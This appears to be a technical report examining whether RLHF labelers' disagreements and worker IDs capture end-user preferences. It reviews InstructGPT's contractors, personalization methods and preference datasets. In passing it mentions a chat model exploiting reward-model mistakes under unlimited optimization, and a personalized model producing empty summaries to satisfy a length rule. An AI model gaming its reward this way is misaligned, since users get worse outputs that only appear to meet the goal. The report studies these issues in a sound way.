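# Do paid labelers' individual differences measure what end users prefer?

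## Paid labelers, end users and the question of whose preferences are learned

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on people's judgments of its responses. Developers adopted it because almost anyone can pick the better of two answers, even though nobody can write a formula for a good one. It became famous with ChatGPT, which OpenAI released in late 2022, and is now one of several stages in training a chat model. The judgments come largely from labelers, whom a company or research team pays to judge model outputs. Labelers may be contractors, online crowdworkers or people recruited for a study. End users, by contrast, use a model for their own purposes and aren't paid to judge it.

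Labelers often disagree. Personalization researchers tend to treat this disagreement as useful because they assume each labeler is something like a user, with tastes and values that a model could learn to serve. Whether that assumption holds depends on why labelers disagree.

### From a comparison to a trained model

RLHF starts from a model that already follows instructions and adds three steps. First, a labeler reads a prompt with two or more responses and marks the better one. Each choice gives a preference pair, which is two responses to the same prompt and a record of which one the labeler chose. Second, developers use many thousands of these pairs to fit a reward model, a separate model that rates a response to a prompt with a single number. Third, the chat model writes responses to new prompts, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the chat model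 so that high-scoring responses become more likely. Developers usually add a penalty for moving too far from the starting model, because optimizing the score without limit can lead the chat model to exploit the reward model's mistakes. Labelers take no part in this last step, so their choices affect the chat model only through the reward model.

Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) give an example of a preference pair in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a survey written for statisticians. Someone asked who the South African president is. One model answered "Jacob Zuma", which was out of date. Another named Cyril Ramaphosa and added that positions change and that the latest sources are worth checking. The person preferred the second answer, which was correct but also longer and more cautious. The pair doesn't show which of these properties mattered.

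The usual link between choices and scores is the Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952. If the reward model gives response A the score $r_A$ and response B the score $r_B$, the probability that a labeler chooses A is

$$P(A \text{ over } B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

If the Ramaphosa answer scores 1.5 and the Zuma answer 0.5, the difference is 1, and the formula gives a probability of 0.73 that a labeler prefers the Ramaphosa answer. Equal scores would give 0.5, and a difference of 3 would give 0.95. Scores of 101.5 and 100.5 would give 0.73 again, because only the difference enters the formula. Liu and colleagues point out that pairwise choices can therefore show how responses compare but can never determine the absolute level of a reward.

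Developers fit the reward model by searching for the scores that make the recorded choices most probable. For each pair, they compute a penalty, the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the actual choice. In the example, the penalty is 0.31 if the labeler chose Ramaphosa and 1.31 if the labeler chose Zuma, so an unexpected choice changes the scores more than an expected one.

Suppose neither of two answers is wrong, one is brief and the other thorough, and 73 of 100 labelers choose the thorough one. The best-fitting difference in scores is again about 1. Two different populations could produce that count. In one, 27 people always want the brief answer and 73 always want the thorough one. In the other, all 100 lean toward the thorough answer, but each picks the brief one about 27% of the time, through inattention or because the two seem nearly equal. A pooled reward model,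 which developers train on everyone's labels without regard to who gave them, comes out the same in both cases, even though personalization could help the first population a great deal and the second not at all.

### The forty contractors behind InstructGPT

The best-documented group of labelers is the one OpenAI hired for InstructGPT, the model that preceded ChatGPT. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu et al., 2022) describes a team of about 40 contractors found through the freelancing site Upwork and the data company Scale AI. For each prompt, a contractor ranked four to nine responses, which produced 6 to 36 pairs. The reward model's training set held about 33,000 prompts, four fifths of them written by OpenAI's customers and the rest by labelers.

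Every labeler had to pass a screening to join the team. The researchers labeled a set of texts for sensitive content and ranked a set of model responses themselves, then measured how often each candidate agreed with them. They also graded the candidates' own answers to delicate prompts and asked which topics or cultural groups each candidate felt able to judge. The soft cutoffs were 75% agreement with the researchers on flagging and on comparisons, and a grade of 6 out of 7 for the written answers. Candidates whose rankings regularly differed from the researchers' were unlikely to be selected, whatever the reason. The screening therefore removed some of the variety that a personalization researcher would hope to find, before any training labels were collected.

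Considerable disagreement remained among the training labelers, who agreed with one another 72.6% of the time. A second group, from the same vendors but without the screening test, agreed 77.3% of the time. If the screening had selected for like-mindedness, one would expect the first group to agree more. Agreement rates depend heavily on what people compare as well as on who they are. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), OpenAI's earlier work on summaries, reported rates from about 65% for the least proficient labelers on the hardest comparisons to about 85% for the most proficient on the easiest. Guessing would give 50%.

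Labelers could agree only about 73% of the time even if they all had the same preferences. This would happen if each picked the commonly preferred response 84% of the time and made errors independently. In the summary project, researchers agreed with each other on about 65% of the hardest comparisons and 80% of the easiest, but on about 95% of those they had discussed together. The higher agreement on discussed comparisons hints that much of the disagreement did not come from fixed preferences, though discussion can produce conformity as well as clear up misreadings.

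Ouyang and colleagues ran a test that bears more directly on individual differences. They divided their labelers into five groups, trained reward models on four groups at a time, and checked how well those models predicted the choices of the group left out. Accuracy was 69.6%, compared with 72.4% for labelers whose choices were in the training data. The drop was only 2.8 percentage points, so most of what the models had learned was common to the labelers. Some of what the labelers shared may have come from the job, though, since they all worked from the same written instructions and took their questions to the same researchers in a shared chat room. The instructions told them to put helpfulness to the user first during training, but truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluations.

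Under the heading "Who are we aligning to?", the paper's authors first list the labelers, and note that the labelers' preferences reflect the instructions and "the context in which they received them (as a paid job)". They then list themselves, because they wrote the instructions and ruled on the edge cases, and OpenAI's customers, because their prompts set the topics. Those customers had come off a waitlist that began with OpenAI employees. Of the 19 labelers who answered a survey about themselves, 22% were Filipino, 22% Bangladeshi and 17% American, and about three quarters were under 35. The authors do not claim that any of these groups is the right source of preferences. They suggest, as one path, a model that can adapt to the preferences of particular groups, which is close to what personalization research later took up. Their own data would have been a weak basis for such a model because,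 to save money, most comparisons were judged by only one contractor each.

In the same year, by contrast, Anthropic's researchers did not filter workers on agreement, according to *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026). They banned a small number for very poor work, selected the rest mainly for the sophistication and variety of their conversations with the model, and let them interpret "helpful" and "harmless" "as they see fit". This policy preserves more of the variation between workers. But when the company leaves a word undefined and two workers choose differently, their choices don't show whether they want different things or interpreted the word differently.

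### How labs recruit labelers now

Much less of this information is available for later models. Chalkidis (2025), in *Decoding Alignment*, reviewed the public documents for six model families, including GPT, Claude, Gemini and Llama. He found little on how the companies select and train their labelers or on how the labelers' backgrounds might shape the data, and he criticizes recent work for disclosing nothing about how human feedback was collected. Information about the current workforce comes mostly from journalists and from people who have bought data themselves.

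Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) describes how labs buy preference labels. A lab signs a contract with a data vendor, and they agree on a long document of instructions, priorities and corner cases. The labels then arrive in weekly batches, typically over six weeks. The first weeks are for calibration, and the lab expects to discard more of the early batches than of the later ones. A small contract costs around half a million dollars. Labs also use other models to produce judgments, and the balance between human and machine labels in the newest systems is not public. But Lambert reports that leading labs still treat human preference data as a competitive advantage. Many applications now also collect choices directly from end users.

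The people who work for labeling vendors have changed since 2022. Mercor, a three-year-old company whose clients have included OpenAI and Anthropic, pays doctors, lawyers and others to help machines perform like professionals, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2025). The Star's *The work of helping AI destroy work* (2026) reports that by August 2026 Mercor was paying 30,000 contractors a total of more than US$4 million a day. Bianet's *Humans in the machine* (2026) describes the wider workforce as a mix of professionals facing layoffs, underemployed writers, full-time employees with a side job, and recent graduates with advanced degrees who cannot find other work.

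Their tasks have changed too, which matters more here. The fullest account is 凤凰网's *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* (2026), a feature on a Chinese news site about professionals who train AI systems after losing work to them. Companies had found that training chatbots on ratings made them good at sounding clever but not reliable enough. Software was the exception, because a program can check whether code runs. To make work such as financial analysis or advertising copy checkable in a similar way, the companies began paying professionals to write detailed criteria for good work. A former content marketer, under the pseudonym Katya, joined several hundred people who invented user questions, wrote an ideal answer to each, and listed what made it ideal. One task took hours. Nobody told her whose model she was training, and managers spoke only of "the client". On her next project she graded conversations between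 a chatbot and real users, many of them apparently people in Malaysia and Vietnam practicing their English, against set criteria such as whether the chatbot had followed instructions and used a suitable tone.

InstructGPT contractors could ask questions of the researchers, but Katya was two steps removed from the researchers and worked for an unnamed client. On her second project, she had to apply a standard to strangers' conversations. Detailed criteria probably make labels more uniform and more useful for training. They also leave less room for labelers' own tastes, so the remaining differences between labelers may come more from how they interpret the criteria.

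### What a labeler's difference would have to be

Many public datasets attach a worker ID to each label, an anonymous code that links all the labels one person gave. Return to the brief and the thorough answer, and suppose that the labels under one ID favor brief answers far more often than other people's labels do. A personalization method can take that ID as an input and learn to predict the labeler's next choice. For the prediction to tell a developer anything about what a user wants, three things have to be true:

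1. The labeler differs from the others consistently, and would lean the same way on another day.
2. The labeler differs because of values or tastes.
3. The difference carries over to ordinary use, when the labeler is an end user with a problem of their own.

A labeler's choice between a brief answer and a thorough one may not show what they would want as a user. A labeler with no opinion may choose the brief answer today and the thorough one tomorrow. Survey researchers call this kind of response a non-attitude. Another may choose the brief answer every time because the instructions warn against answers that are "overly long or rambling", as InstructGPT's did, and they read the warning as a rule about word count. That is a stable difference, but it has nothing to do with what the labeler likes. A third may sincerely enjoy short answers while working through a long queue of other people's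 questions, but want every detail when the question concerns their own tax return.

A dataset with worker IDs can establish consistency at most. The reason is visible in the Bradley–Terry formula. Write labeler $i$'s score for a response as

$$r_i = r + v_i + a_i$$

where $r$ is the score common to all labelers, $v_i$ is the part due to this person's values and tastes, and $a_i$ is an artifact, a pattern that comes from the way the researchers collected the labels. Say the common score favors the thorough answer by 1, and this labeler's personal terms together shift the difference by −2. The total is −1, and the labeler chooses the thorough answer 27% of the time. A shift of −2 that is all taste predicts exactly the same choices as a shift of −2 that is all artifact. Ten thousand more labels from the same person on the same job would measure the −2 more precisely and do nothing to divide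 it. Nor does it help to test the method on labels held back from training, since the labeler gave those under the same instructions, and an artifact predicts them as well as a taste does.

Even testing whether labelers differ consistently requires more than labeler IDs. If two labelers saw different prompts, their records may differ for that reason. An analyst needs many labels per person, and preferably some response pairs that several people judged or that one person judged twice.

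Lambert lists as an open question in the field whether preference data from a professional setting can "provide suitable transfer to downstream users". He also asks whether professional crowdworkers who are given a set of preferences to apply follow "the instructions or their innate values". OpenAI's test on left-out labelers cannot answer either question, because it compared contractors with other contractors on the same task. Enough of Katya's grades for the English learners would show how she applies a client's standard of tone, but to learn what tone she would want from a chatbot while looking for a flat, someone would have to observe her doing that.

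## How personalization methods turn a worker ID into a user

A personalized reward model's score for a response depends on the prompt, the response and the labeler, who is identified by a worker ID. Methods for building these models differ mainly in how much one labeler's choices affect the predictions about another.

### From a separate model to a learned vector

The simplest personalization method trains a separate reward model on each person's choices. *TIGER* (2026), a system for suggesting research ideas, trains five copies of the same open-weight language model, each on one researcher's ratings and rankings. This method would be hard to beat with unlimited data, because it keeps other people's tastes out of each model, but data are limited. *Beyond Majority Voting* (2026) trains one model per labeler for tasks such as judging the sentiment of a text, and its models were weak for labelers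 who had contributed few labels.

Another option, which takes less computation, is to train one reward model for everybody and write the ID into the prompt. The model's input might then begin with "user 17", followed by the question and the response. If worker 17 keeps choosing brief answers, the model can learn to score brief answers higher when the input begins with that label. *When Personalization Meets Reality* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2025) tested this on a synthetic dataset in which the supposed users hold opposite preferences. The model did not learn the individual preferences, and more training data did not help.

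Personalized RLHF, or P-RLHF, replaces the written label with a vector, which is a list of numbers that training can adjust. Li, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *Personalized Language Modeling from Personalized Human Feedback*, give labeler $i$ the vector

$$e_i = e_0 + o_i$$

where $e_0$ is a generic vector that everybody shares and $o_i$ is that labeler's personal offset. The vector goes in front of the prompt, as if it were a few extra words. A person whom the model has never met gets $e_0$ alone.

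Training mixes a personal and a shared penalty. For a prompt $x$ on which labeler $i$ chose response A over response B, the penalty in its reward-model form is

$$L = -\alpha \log P(A \text{ over } B \mid x, e_i) - (1-\alpha) \log P(A \text{ over } B \mid x, e_0)$$

The number $\alpha$, between 0 and 1, sets the balance. Li and colleagues used 0.5 in their main experiments. They applied the idea to direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains the chat model on preference pairs without a separate reward model, but the penalty has the same structure.

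Suppose labeler 17 chooses the brief answer. The model gives that choice a probability of 27% with the generic vector, for a penalty of 1.31, and 73% with labeler 17's own vector, for a penalty of 0.31. Weighting the two penalties equally ($\alpha = 0.5$) gives a total of 0.81. Training could lower this total by moving either vector toward brief answers, but most other labelers chose the thorough answer, and training on their choices moves the generic vector back. Whatever consistently sets labeler 17 apart therefore ends up in $o_{17}$. In the notation of the previous section, the offset includes both values and artifacts, $v_i + a_i$, and the penalty does not separate them.

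### Clusters and shared features

If labelers resemble one another, a method can pool the data of similar ones. Park, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *RLHF from Heterogeneous Feedback via Personalization and Preference Aggregation*, sort labelers into a fixed number of clusters with one reward model each. A labeler belongs to the cluster whose model makes that labeler's recorded choices most probable. The paper proves an error bound showing that with more clusters, each model fits its members better but has fewer choices to learn from. In Li and colleagues' softer version, each labeler's vector is a weighted mixture of a few shared vectors.

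Li and colleagues took their clustering method from research on crowdsourcing. Crowdsourcing researchers usually assume that every item has a correct label and that workers report it with errors. They describe each worker by a confusion matrix, a table of how often the worker gives each label for each true label. Later work grouped workers whose errors followed similar patterns. Li and colleagues used the same mathematics to group workers, but interpreted the patterns as preferences rather than errors.

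Other researchers still read them as errors. Agarwal, Shejole and colleagues (2026), in *Finding the Signal in the Spam*, estimate a reward and each worker's reliability jointly from pairwise choices. They use the Boltzmann-rational model, which in its usual form multiplies the difference in scores by a competence number $\beta_i$:

$$P_i(A \text{ over } B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\beta_i (r_A - r_B)}}$$

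If the common scores differ by 1, a worker with $\beta_i = 2$ picks the better response 88% of the time, one with 0.5 picks it 62% of the time, and one with 0 is guessing. The formula has no term for taste, so it treats as careless a worker who often chooses the brief answer when others want the thorough one. P-RLHF would record a personal preference for brevity from the same choices. The researcher's choice of model therefore determines whether disagreement counts as error or preference.

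Google DeepMind's reward features divide the work differently. Barreto, Dumoulin and colleagues (2025), in *Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features*, train a model that gives every response a short list of feature values, written $\phi$, and give every person $h$ a matching list of weights $w_h$. The score is the weighted sum:

$$r_h(x, y) = \langle \phi(x, y), w_h \rangle$$

where $x$ is the prompt and $y$ the response. Imagine two features, detail and caution, on which the thorough answer is higher than the brief one by 2 and by 1. A person with weights of 1 and 0 gives the thorough answer a lead of 2 and picks it 88% of the time. A person with weights of −1 and 1 gives it a lead of −1 and picks it 27% of the time. Real features have no such names, since training finds whatever lists best explain the recorded choices.

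Learning the features requires many choices from many people, each labeled with what the paper calls "(non-identifying) rater IDs". The features then stay fixed. A newcomer ranks about 30 pairs of responses, and a simple statistical fit estimates that person's weights. The paper also shows that, with a fixed number of raters, part of the error bound remains no matter how many choices each rater makes. For a given budget, the bound is therefore lowest when every choice comes from a different rater. Collecting data this way would help cover a population but make it impossible to check any rater's consistency.

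Barreto and colleagues mostly tested the method on artificial raters. They computed 13 properties of each response, such as its length and its number of adverbs, and defined each user by which properties they liked and which they disliked, which allows 8,192 different users. Given ten example choices from each of 500 new users, the model correctly predicted about 70% of their further choices. GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro, given the same examples in their prompts, did no better than chance.

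### A profile inferred from a few choices

Variational preference learning (VPL), which Poddar and colleagues introduced in 2024, infers a profile from a person's past choices instead of storing a vector for each ID. One network, the encoder, converts a handful of choices into a latent variable, which serves as a short numerical profile, and a second network uses that profile to score new responses. VPL can therefore compute a profile for anyone who has made a few choices. Worker IDs still matter in training, because each set of choices given to the encoder has to come from one person.

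Nam, Wan and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to summarize user information for personalized reinforcement learning from human feedback*, replace the numerical profile with a summary of the person that a language model writes from past conversations. A summary has the advantage that people can read and correct it.

Even under ideal conditions, it is uncertain how much a few choices reveal about a user. *CoPL* (Choi, Cho and colleagues, 2025) simulated 10,000 users who made eight choices each, half putting helpfulness first and half honesty. A pooled reward model was right 74.5% of the time on pairs where the two groups agreed and 49.9% of the time where they differed, as expected of a model that cannot tell the groups apart. VPL scored 72.7% and 50.3%. Over all pairs, VPL and P-RLHF's per-ID vectors both scored slightly below the pooled model. These two methods learned almost nothing about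 the users, even though the simulation left out fatigue, misread instructions and changes of mind. CoPL, which links people through responses they have both judged, was right 63.8% of the time overall, compared with 61.8% for the pooled model and 64.5% for a model that knew each user's group.

### Where the IDs come from

Most experiments of this kind draw on three kinds of data. The largest collection of human choices with worker IDs is Reddit TL;DR ("too long; didn't read"), which comes from OpenAI's work on summaries. Paid workers saw a post from the discussion site Reddit with two machine-written summaries and chose the better one. According to *Exploring Re-inforcement Learning via Human Feedback under User Heterogeneity* (Shashidhar, Mishra and Kotecha, 2026), the training part holds 92,900 comparisons by 53 workers and the test part 86,100 by 63 workers, with 40 workers appearing in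 both. The busiest workers each made thousands of choices, which is the kind of data a personalization method needs. But the workers had not written the posts, which described such things as quarrels and job interviews, and they had no use for the summaries.

PRISM comes closer to ordinary use. Its 1,500 paid participants, from 75 countries, wrote their own prompts and rated answers from about twenty language models. Each held up to six conversations, some on any subject they liked and others on values or a controversial issue. They also filled in a survey about their background and what they wanted from a chatbot. Because they rated answers to their own prompts, their judgments were first-party, though they wrote those prompts because a study had recruited them. PRISM also has less data per person than TL;DR. It contains roughly 8,000 conversations, between five and six per person, and Dong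 and colleagues consider it too small for modeling individuals well.

In the third kind of dataset, the IDs belong to simulated users. In P-SOUPS, GPT-4 simulates people with opposite tastes, such as a preference for expert or simple language. In Personal-LLM, eight existing reward models serve as the users, and each always chooses the response it scores higher. Nam and colleagues also used the Pets dataset, where half of the users want to talk about dogs and half about cats.

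The papers use the word "user" across all these kinds of data, which makes it easy to move between them. Park and colleagues write of "human labelers (or users)". In P-RLHF, the identifier can be "an assigned annotator or user id". Dong and colleagues select "five annotators (worker IDs)" from TL;DR and count them in a column headed "#Users". They later say that TL;DR and Personal-LLM better reflect "natural distributions of user preferences" than P-SOUPS does. Shashidhar and colleagues say they will call the labelers workers, then sort "21 users" into groups. Nam and colleagues call PRISM "real user data".

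Some of this is only notation, since $u$ for user is a convenient label for the person in a formula. Barreto and colleagues are more careful than most. They define raters as the users who ranked the examples, and they warn that an average over raters is a good guide only if the raters represent the target users. But their definition still makes every rater a user, so the mathematics can't represent someone who judges differently at work than at home. They also run experiments with existing reward models as the users, and conjecture that their method would do even better with "the real users underlying these models". Those people are the ones who supplied the models' training judgments, and they were often labelers.

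The assumption that labelers are users also affects what researchers worry about. Park and colleagues design a system of charges to stop labelers from exaggerating their preferences in order to pull a shared model toward their own taste. People who will use the model might well try that, but a contractor who will never use it has little reason to, and more reason to finish the batch quickly or guess what the client wants.

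### How much could personalization gain?

Dong and colleagues ran the most systematic comparison, testing eight approaches on P-SOUPS, TL;DR and Personal-LLM. These included a pooled reward model, a separate model for each person, putting the person's ID in the prompt, P-RLHF's mixed penalty and VPL. Another, retrieval, looked up three similar past choices by the same person and showed them to a language model. Before comparing the methods, they examined how much personalization could improve results on each dataset.

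They call this quantity the room for personalization. It is the gap between the accuracy of a pooled reward model and the accuracy that a person's own consistency allows. No model can reliably predict choices that the person makes at random. Suppose someone has a favorite in every pair and picks it with probability $p$, slipping independently each time. The best possible model is then right a share $p$ of the time, and the person gives the same answer twice with probability

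$$T = p^2 + (1-p)^2$$

$T$ is the test–retest agreement. If a labeler repeats 82% of their choices, $p$ is 90%, so personalization could add at most 18 points to a pooled model's accuracy of 72%. If the labeler repeats only 65%, $p$ is about 77% and the maximum falls to 5 points. A better pooled model might gain some of those points without knowing who is judging.

The three datasets differ sharply in the figures that Dong and colleagues report for them:

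| Dataset | "Users" | Items with any dissent | Items where at least 30% dissent | Each user's match with the majority | Consistency |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P-SOUPS | 6 simulated | 100% | 98% | 51–59% | perfect by construction |
| TL;DR | 5 workers | 49% | 27% | 81–87% | ? |
| Personal-LLM | 8 reward models | 87% | 16% | 33–93% | perfect by construction |

Dong and colleagues had no repeated judgments from the TL;DR workers, so they could not measure the workers' consistency. They suggest that people's consistency probably does not exceed 0.9, because psychologists like to see a Cronbach's alpha between 0.7 and 0.9. That statistic measures how closely answers to the different questions in a questionnaire are related, so it doesn't translate directly into a ceiling on accuracy. If the ceiling were nevertheless 90%, personalization could add only 3 to 9 percentage points on TL;DR to the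 accuracy of a model that always predicted the majority's choice.

The workers' agreement with the majority is also weaker evidence of individual taste than it first appears. Suppose five workers have identical preferences, and each picks the commonly preferred summary 84% of the time, with independent errors. In the previous section, this error rate was enough to produce the disagreement among InstructGPT's labelers. On items that all five judge, each worker would match the majority about 85% of the time, counting their own vote. At least one would dissent on 58% of items, and two would dissent on 18%. The reported figures are 81–87%, 49% and 27%. Dissent in TL;DR is more concentrated on certain items than this model predicts, as one would expect if some pairs of summaries are harder to tell apart than others. The workers may also have had different tastes, but these numbers can be explained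 without assuming that they did.

On TL;DR, the pooled model performed about as well as every other method except retrieval. Retrieval came close to random guessing on all three datasets, which Dong and colleagues attribute to the limits of their 7-billion-parameter model. Where the simulated users disagreed strongly, performance differed by up to 36% between methods. P-RLHF's approach performed best overall, beating separate models for each person by up to 6%. One of the reward models in Personal-LLM agreed with the majority on only 33% of items. The pooled model predicted its preferences poorly, P-RLHF's approach was partly successful, and a separate model predicted them well.

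Dong and colleagues also took a reward model already trained for safety and reasoning and adapted it to individual users. On P-SOUPS and Personal-LLM, the adapted model predicted users' choices better, but its scores on safety and reasoning tests fell by up to 20%. On TL;DR, neither its predictions nor its test scores changed much.

They conclude from this pattern that the properties of a dataset predict how much personalization will help. The conclusion is plausible, but for TL;DR they had only half of what their definition requires. Low disagreement implies that personalization can help little, but high disagreement doesn't necessarily mean it can help much, because inconsistent workers also disagree.

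### The gains others report on TL;DR

Three other papers report that personalization helps on TL;DR. P-RLHF, by Li and colleagues, has by far the largest gain, with 91% accuracy for the ten busiest workers, compared with 59% for ordinary DPO. However, Li and colleagues kept only the posts, summaries and worker IDs, and replaced the workers' choices with a rule. They randomly assigned 70% of workers to always prefer the longer summary and 30% to always prefer the shorter one, which split the ten busiest seven to three. They call this setting fully controlled and used it to check whether the method could find preferences that were known to be there.

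The method could learn the preferences of the three workers who now preferred short summaries, and accuracy for them rose from 25% to 94%. For workers outside the training set, accuracy stayed at 55%, since the method had no record of them and used the generic vector. The trained chat model then wrote empty summaries for the three workers, shorter than any example it had seen. Li and colleagues count this as ideal behavior because the rule always favors the shortest text, but nobody who likes short summaries wants an empty one. If a labeler misread an instruction about length, the method would follow that misreading just as closely.

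Shashidhar and colleagues used the workers' real choices. They learned a vector for each of 21 workers, sorted the workers into two clusters by the similarity of their vectors, and trained one reward model per cluster. The pooled model picked the preferred summary 52.1% of the time, and the cluster models 53.2% and 52.7%. They conclude that the cluster models align better with each group, but the improvement is about one percentage point at most, and they report no error bars. All three models predict workers' choices barely better than chance, which makes them poor tools for finding out how workers differ.

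The clusters may be due to chance. With vectors of eight numbers, the most similar pair among the 21 workers had a similarity of 0.80 on a scale from −1 to 1. Random vectors would produce about one pair that similar among the 210 possible pairs. When Shashidhar and colleagues doubled the length of the vectors, the highest similarity they list for the same workers fell to 0.45, and it involved different workers. If the clusters were stable groups of like-minded people, they should have remained after this change.

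Park and colleagues, who also kept the real choices, provide the strongest evidence for a gain. They sampled 5,373 training comparisons from each of the five busiest workers, so that none would dominate, and tested on 1,238 more per worker. With Llama 3 8B as the base, both the personalized and the clustered reward models beat the pooled one by a statistically significant margin ($p < 0.006$).

| Study | Workers | Whose choices | Pooled model | Personalized or clustered models |
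|---|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | 10 busiest | a simulated length rule | 59% | 91% |
| Park and colleagues | 5 busiest | the workers' own | lower | significantly higher |
| Dong and colleagues | 5 busiest | the workers' own | about equal | about equal |
| Shashidhar and colleagues | 21 | the workers' own | 52.1% | 53.2% and 52.7% |

Most of the spread disappears once the simulated choices are set aside. Park and colleagues and Dong and colleagues still differ, because Dong and colleagues copied the rule of taking the five busiest workers but found the methods about alike. Both results can be right. Park and colleagues repeated each experiment three times and compared the methods with a t-test, which can detect a small difference if the runs vary little. Dong and colleagues were looking for large differences across very different datasets, so a gap of one or two points on TL;DR would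 count as "comparable". They also used an older base model, Llama 2 7B, which may have missed subtler patterns. Park and colleagues trained on equal numbers of choices from each worker. In an unbalanced pool, the busiest worker contributes the most choices, so a model may serve that worker well without any personalization.

The number of workers also matters. A method has the best chance of finding what is peculiar to each worker when it has thousands of choices from each of five people, but the gain in that case was small. Those five are also an unusual sample. Workers who stay longest on a job have presumably had the most practice and the most correction from the researchers, which could make their judgments more alike. Using 21 or 40 workers adds variety but provides less data on each additional person. And a significant gain for five workers could come from an artifact, such as one worker's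 habit of penalizing any summary that left out the poster's age, as easily as from a taste.

PRISM records participants' own choices, but Li and colleagues used GPT-4o to judge the chat models they trained on it. GPT-4o compared the responses while playing the participant, with the person's background, stated wishes and other ratings in its prompt. P-RLHF's responses won 62% to 66% of comparisons against ordinary DPO. Ties counted as wins for both sides, so two equally good models could each have scored above 50%. P-RLHF also won about 61% of comparisons against the responses that participants had actually chosen. No participant saw P-RLHF's responses, so this could mean that they were better or that GPT-4o's choices differ from the participants'. The main comparison covered 76 turns from 20 people. Ten of them were not in the training data, so the model had no personal vector for them and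 used the generic vector and their survey answers.

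## What a worker ID can carry besides values

A personalization method can learn any consistent pattern in a labeler's record. So far, this report has used one artifact term, $a_i$, for every such pattern that doesn't come from values or tastes. The term covers several things that require different studies to measure.

### The parts of a choice

Suppose labeler $i$ compares response A with response B at time $t$. The labeler's lean toward A is a sum:

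$$d_{it} = q + v_i + h_i + g_i + s_{it} + \varepsilon_{it}$$

The labeler picks A if the total is above zero and B if it is below. The first term, $q$, is the difference in quality that everyone sees, and $v_i$ comes from the labeler's values and tastes. The old artifact term splits into the labeler's rating habits ($h_i$), reading of the instructions ($g_i$) and state at the time ($s_{it}$), such as being tired or rushed. The last term is chance. If it follows the bell-shaped logistic distribution, the probability of picking A is exactly the Bradley–Terry formula, with the sum of the other five terms as the difference in scores.

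| Part of the choice | Why a labeler might pick the thorough answer | Study that isolates it |
|---|---|---|
| Shared quality, $q$ | The brief answer contains a mistake | Many labelers judge the same pair |
| Values and tastes, $v_i$ | They like detail | Researchers observe the same person outside paid work |
| Rating habits, $h_i$ | They pick the longer answer when unsure | Researchers swap the order of the responses, change the rating scale, or pad one response with repetition |
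| Reading of the instructions, $g_i$ | They take "helpful" to mean "complete" | Researchers assign versions of the instructions at random |
| State at the time, $s_{it}$ | They are too tired to read closely | The same pair comes back at another point in the shift or on another day |
| Chance, $\varepsilon_{it}$ | They clicked the wrong button | The same pair comes back soon afterwards |

When a labeler judges the same pair twice, the first four terms stay the same, so a changed answer must come from state or chance. If a labeler contradicts 20% of their choices within the hour and 30% a week later, the extra 10 percentage points come from state or a real change of mind.

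Randomly assigning labelers to two versions of the instructions gives two groups with the same mix of tastes, so any difference between the groups comes from the wording. This measures the average effect of the wording, but to learn how one labeler reads a rule, a researcher has to give that labeler both versions.

Shuffling the IDs tests whether labelers differ consistently at all. If four people judged a pair, their four answers stay the same, but their IDs are randomly reassigned among those answers. This is done for every pair, and the whole shuffle is repeated several thousand times. Each shuffle breaks the link between answers given by the same person. If the real IDs separate labelers no better than the shuffled ones, the test gives no evidence that the IDs carry any information. If the real IDs do better, the labelers differ in tastes, habits or readings of the instructions, but the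 test can't distinguish between these.

Observing someone outside paid work comes closest to isolating their taste, because the instructions, the queue and the pay are gone. But someone who skims at work may also skim at home. It is also a simplification to add up taste and how people interpret the instructions as if they were separate amounts, since a person who likes detail may read "helpful" as "complete" because of that preference.

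Xu and Jurgens (2026) sort the causes of disagreement in a similar way in *Beyond Consensus*, a survey of more than 110 works. They distinguish causes in the data (such as an ambiguous text), the task (such as its instructions or interface) and the annotators, as labelers are usually called in this research, and they mark causes as systematic or random. They find that existing models neglect the data and the task. This matters for worker IDs because, in a model with no term for the instructions, a difference that the instructions produced between two labelers can only appear in the terms for the labelers.

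*Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* (2025) separates three influences on a rating: which answers the rater would consistently accept, the effect of having to name only one, and error. A labeler who finds both responses acceptable must still pick one, so habits such as choosing the longer response have the most influence when taste gives the labeler the least reason to prefer either.

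### When the ID stands for a batch or a prompt set

An ID can also predict choices when the labelers are all alike. Suppose a lab collects labels in six weekly batches and, at the start of week three, tells its labelers to stop rewarding length. Every labeler picks the longer response 80% of the time before the change and 50% afterwards. Overall, a worker who left after week two picked the longer response 80% of the time, one who joined in week three did so 50% of the time, and one who worked at an even pace throughout did so 60% of the time. A personalization method would identify three kinds of people, although the workers differ only in when they worked.

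Labelers can also seem to have different preferences because they were given different prompts. If programmers get the coding questions, for example, they may seem to prefer short answers because a short answer is often best for those questions. Researchers can avoid this error by having labelers judge overlapping pairs in every batch, then shuffling names only among people who judged the same pair under the same instructions. If they shuffled names across the whole dataset, a change of instructions would look like a difference between people. The stricter test mostly can't be run on the data behind InstructGPT, since most comparisons have a judgment from only one contractor.

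Researchers noticed that worker IDs could carry this sort of information before chat models existed. In *Are We Modeling the Task or the Annotator?*, Geva, Goldberg and Berant (2019) studied three datasets of language problems that crowdworkers had written. The problems had correct answers, so taste had no obvious role, but a model still did better when its input included the ID of the worker who had written the problem. Accuracy rose from 52.2% to 56.4% on OpenBookQA, a set of science questions, and from 82.9% to 84.5% on MNLI, in which the model decides whether one sentence follows from another. On the third dataset, CommonsenseQA, the rise from 53.6% to 55.3% could have been due to chance.

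The model could often identify who wrote a problem without the ID. For the five workers who wrote the most CommonsenseQA problems, it scored between 0.76 and 0.91 on a measure where 1 is perfect. When Geva and colleagues tested models on problems by workers absent from training, accuracy on OpenBookQA was up to 23 percentage points lower than with a random split.

Geva and colleagues tested whether those workers had simply written harder problems. They took the most productive workers one at a time and moved between 10% and 30% of each worker's problems from the test set into the training set. This should have made little difference if the problems were hard in themselves, but accuracy rose by 10 to 20 points on OpenBookQA and CommonsenseQA. It hardly changed on MNLI. The models had been learning the language that particular people used, so testing them on the same people's problems overstated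 their skill at the task. The closest parallel in preference data is where labelers write their own prompts, as in PRISM, because an ID can then predict both what somebody will ask about and how they will judge the answer.

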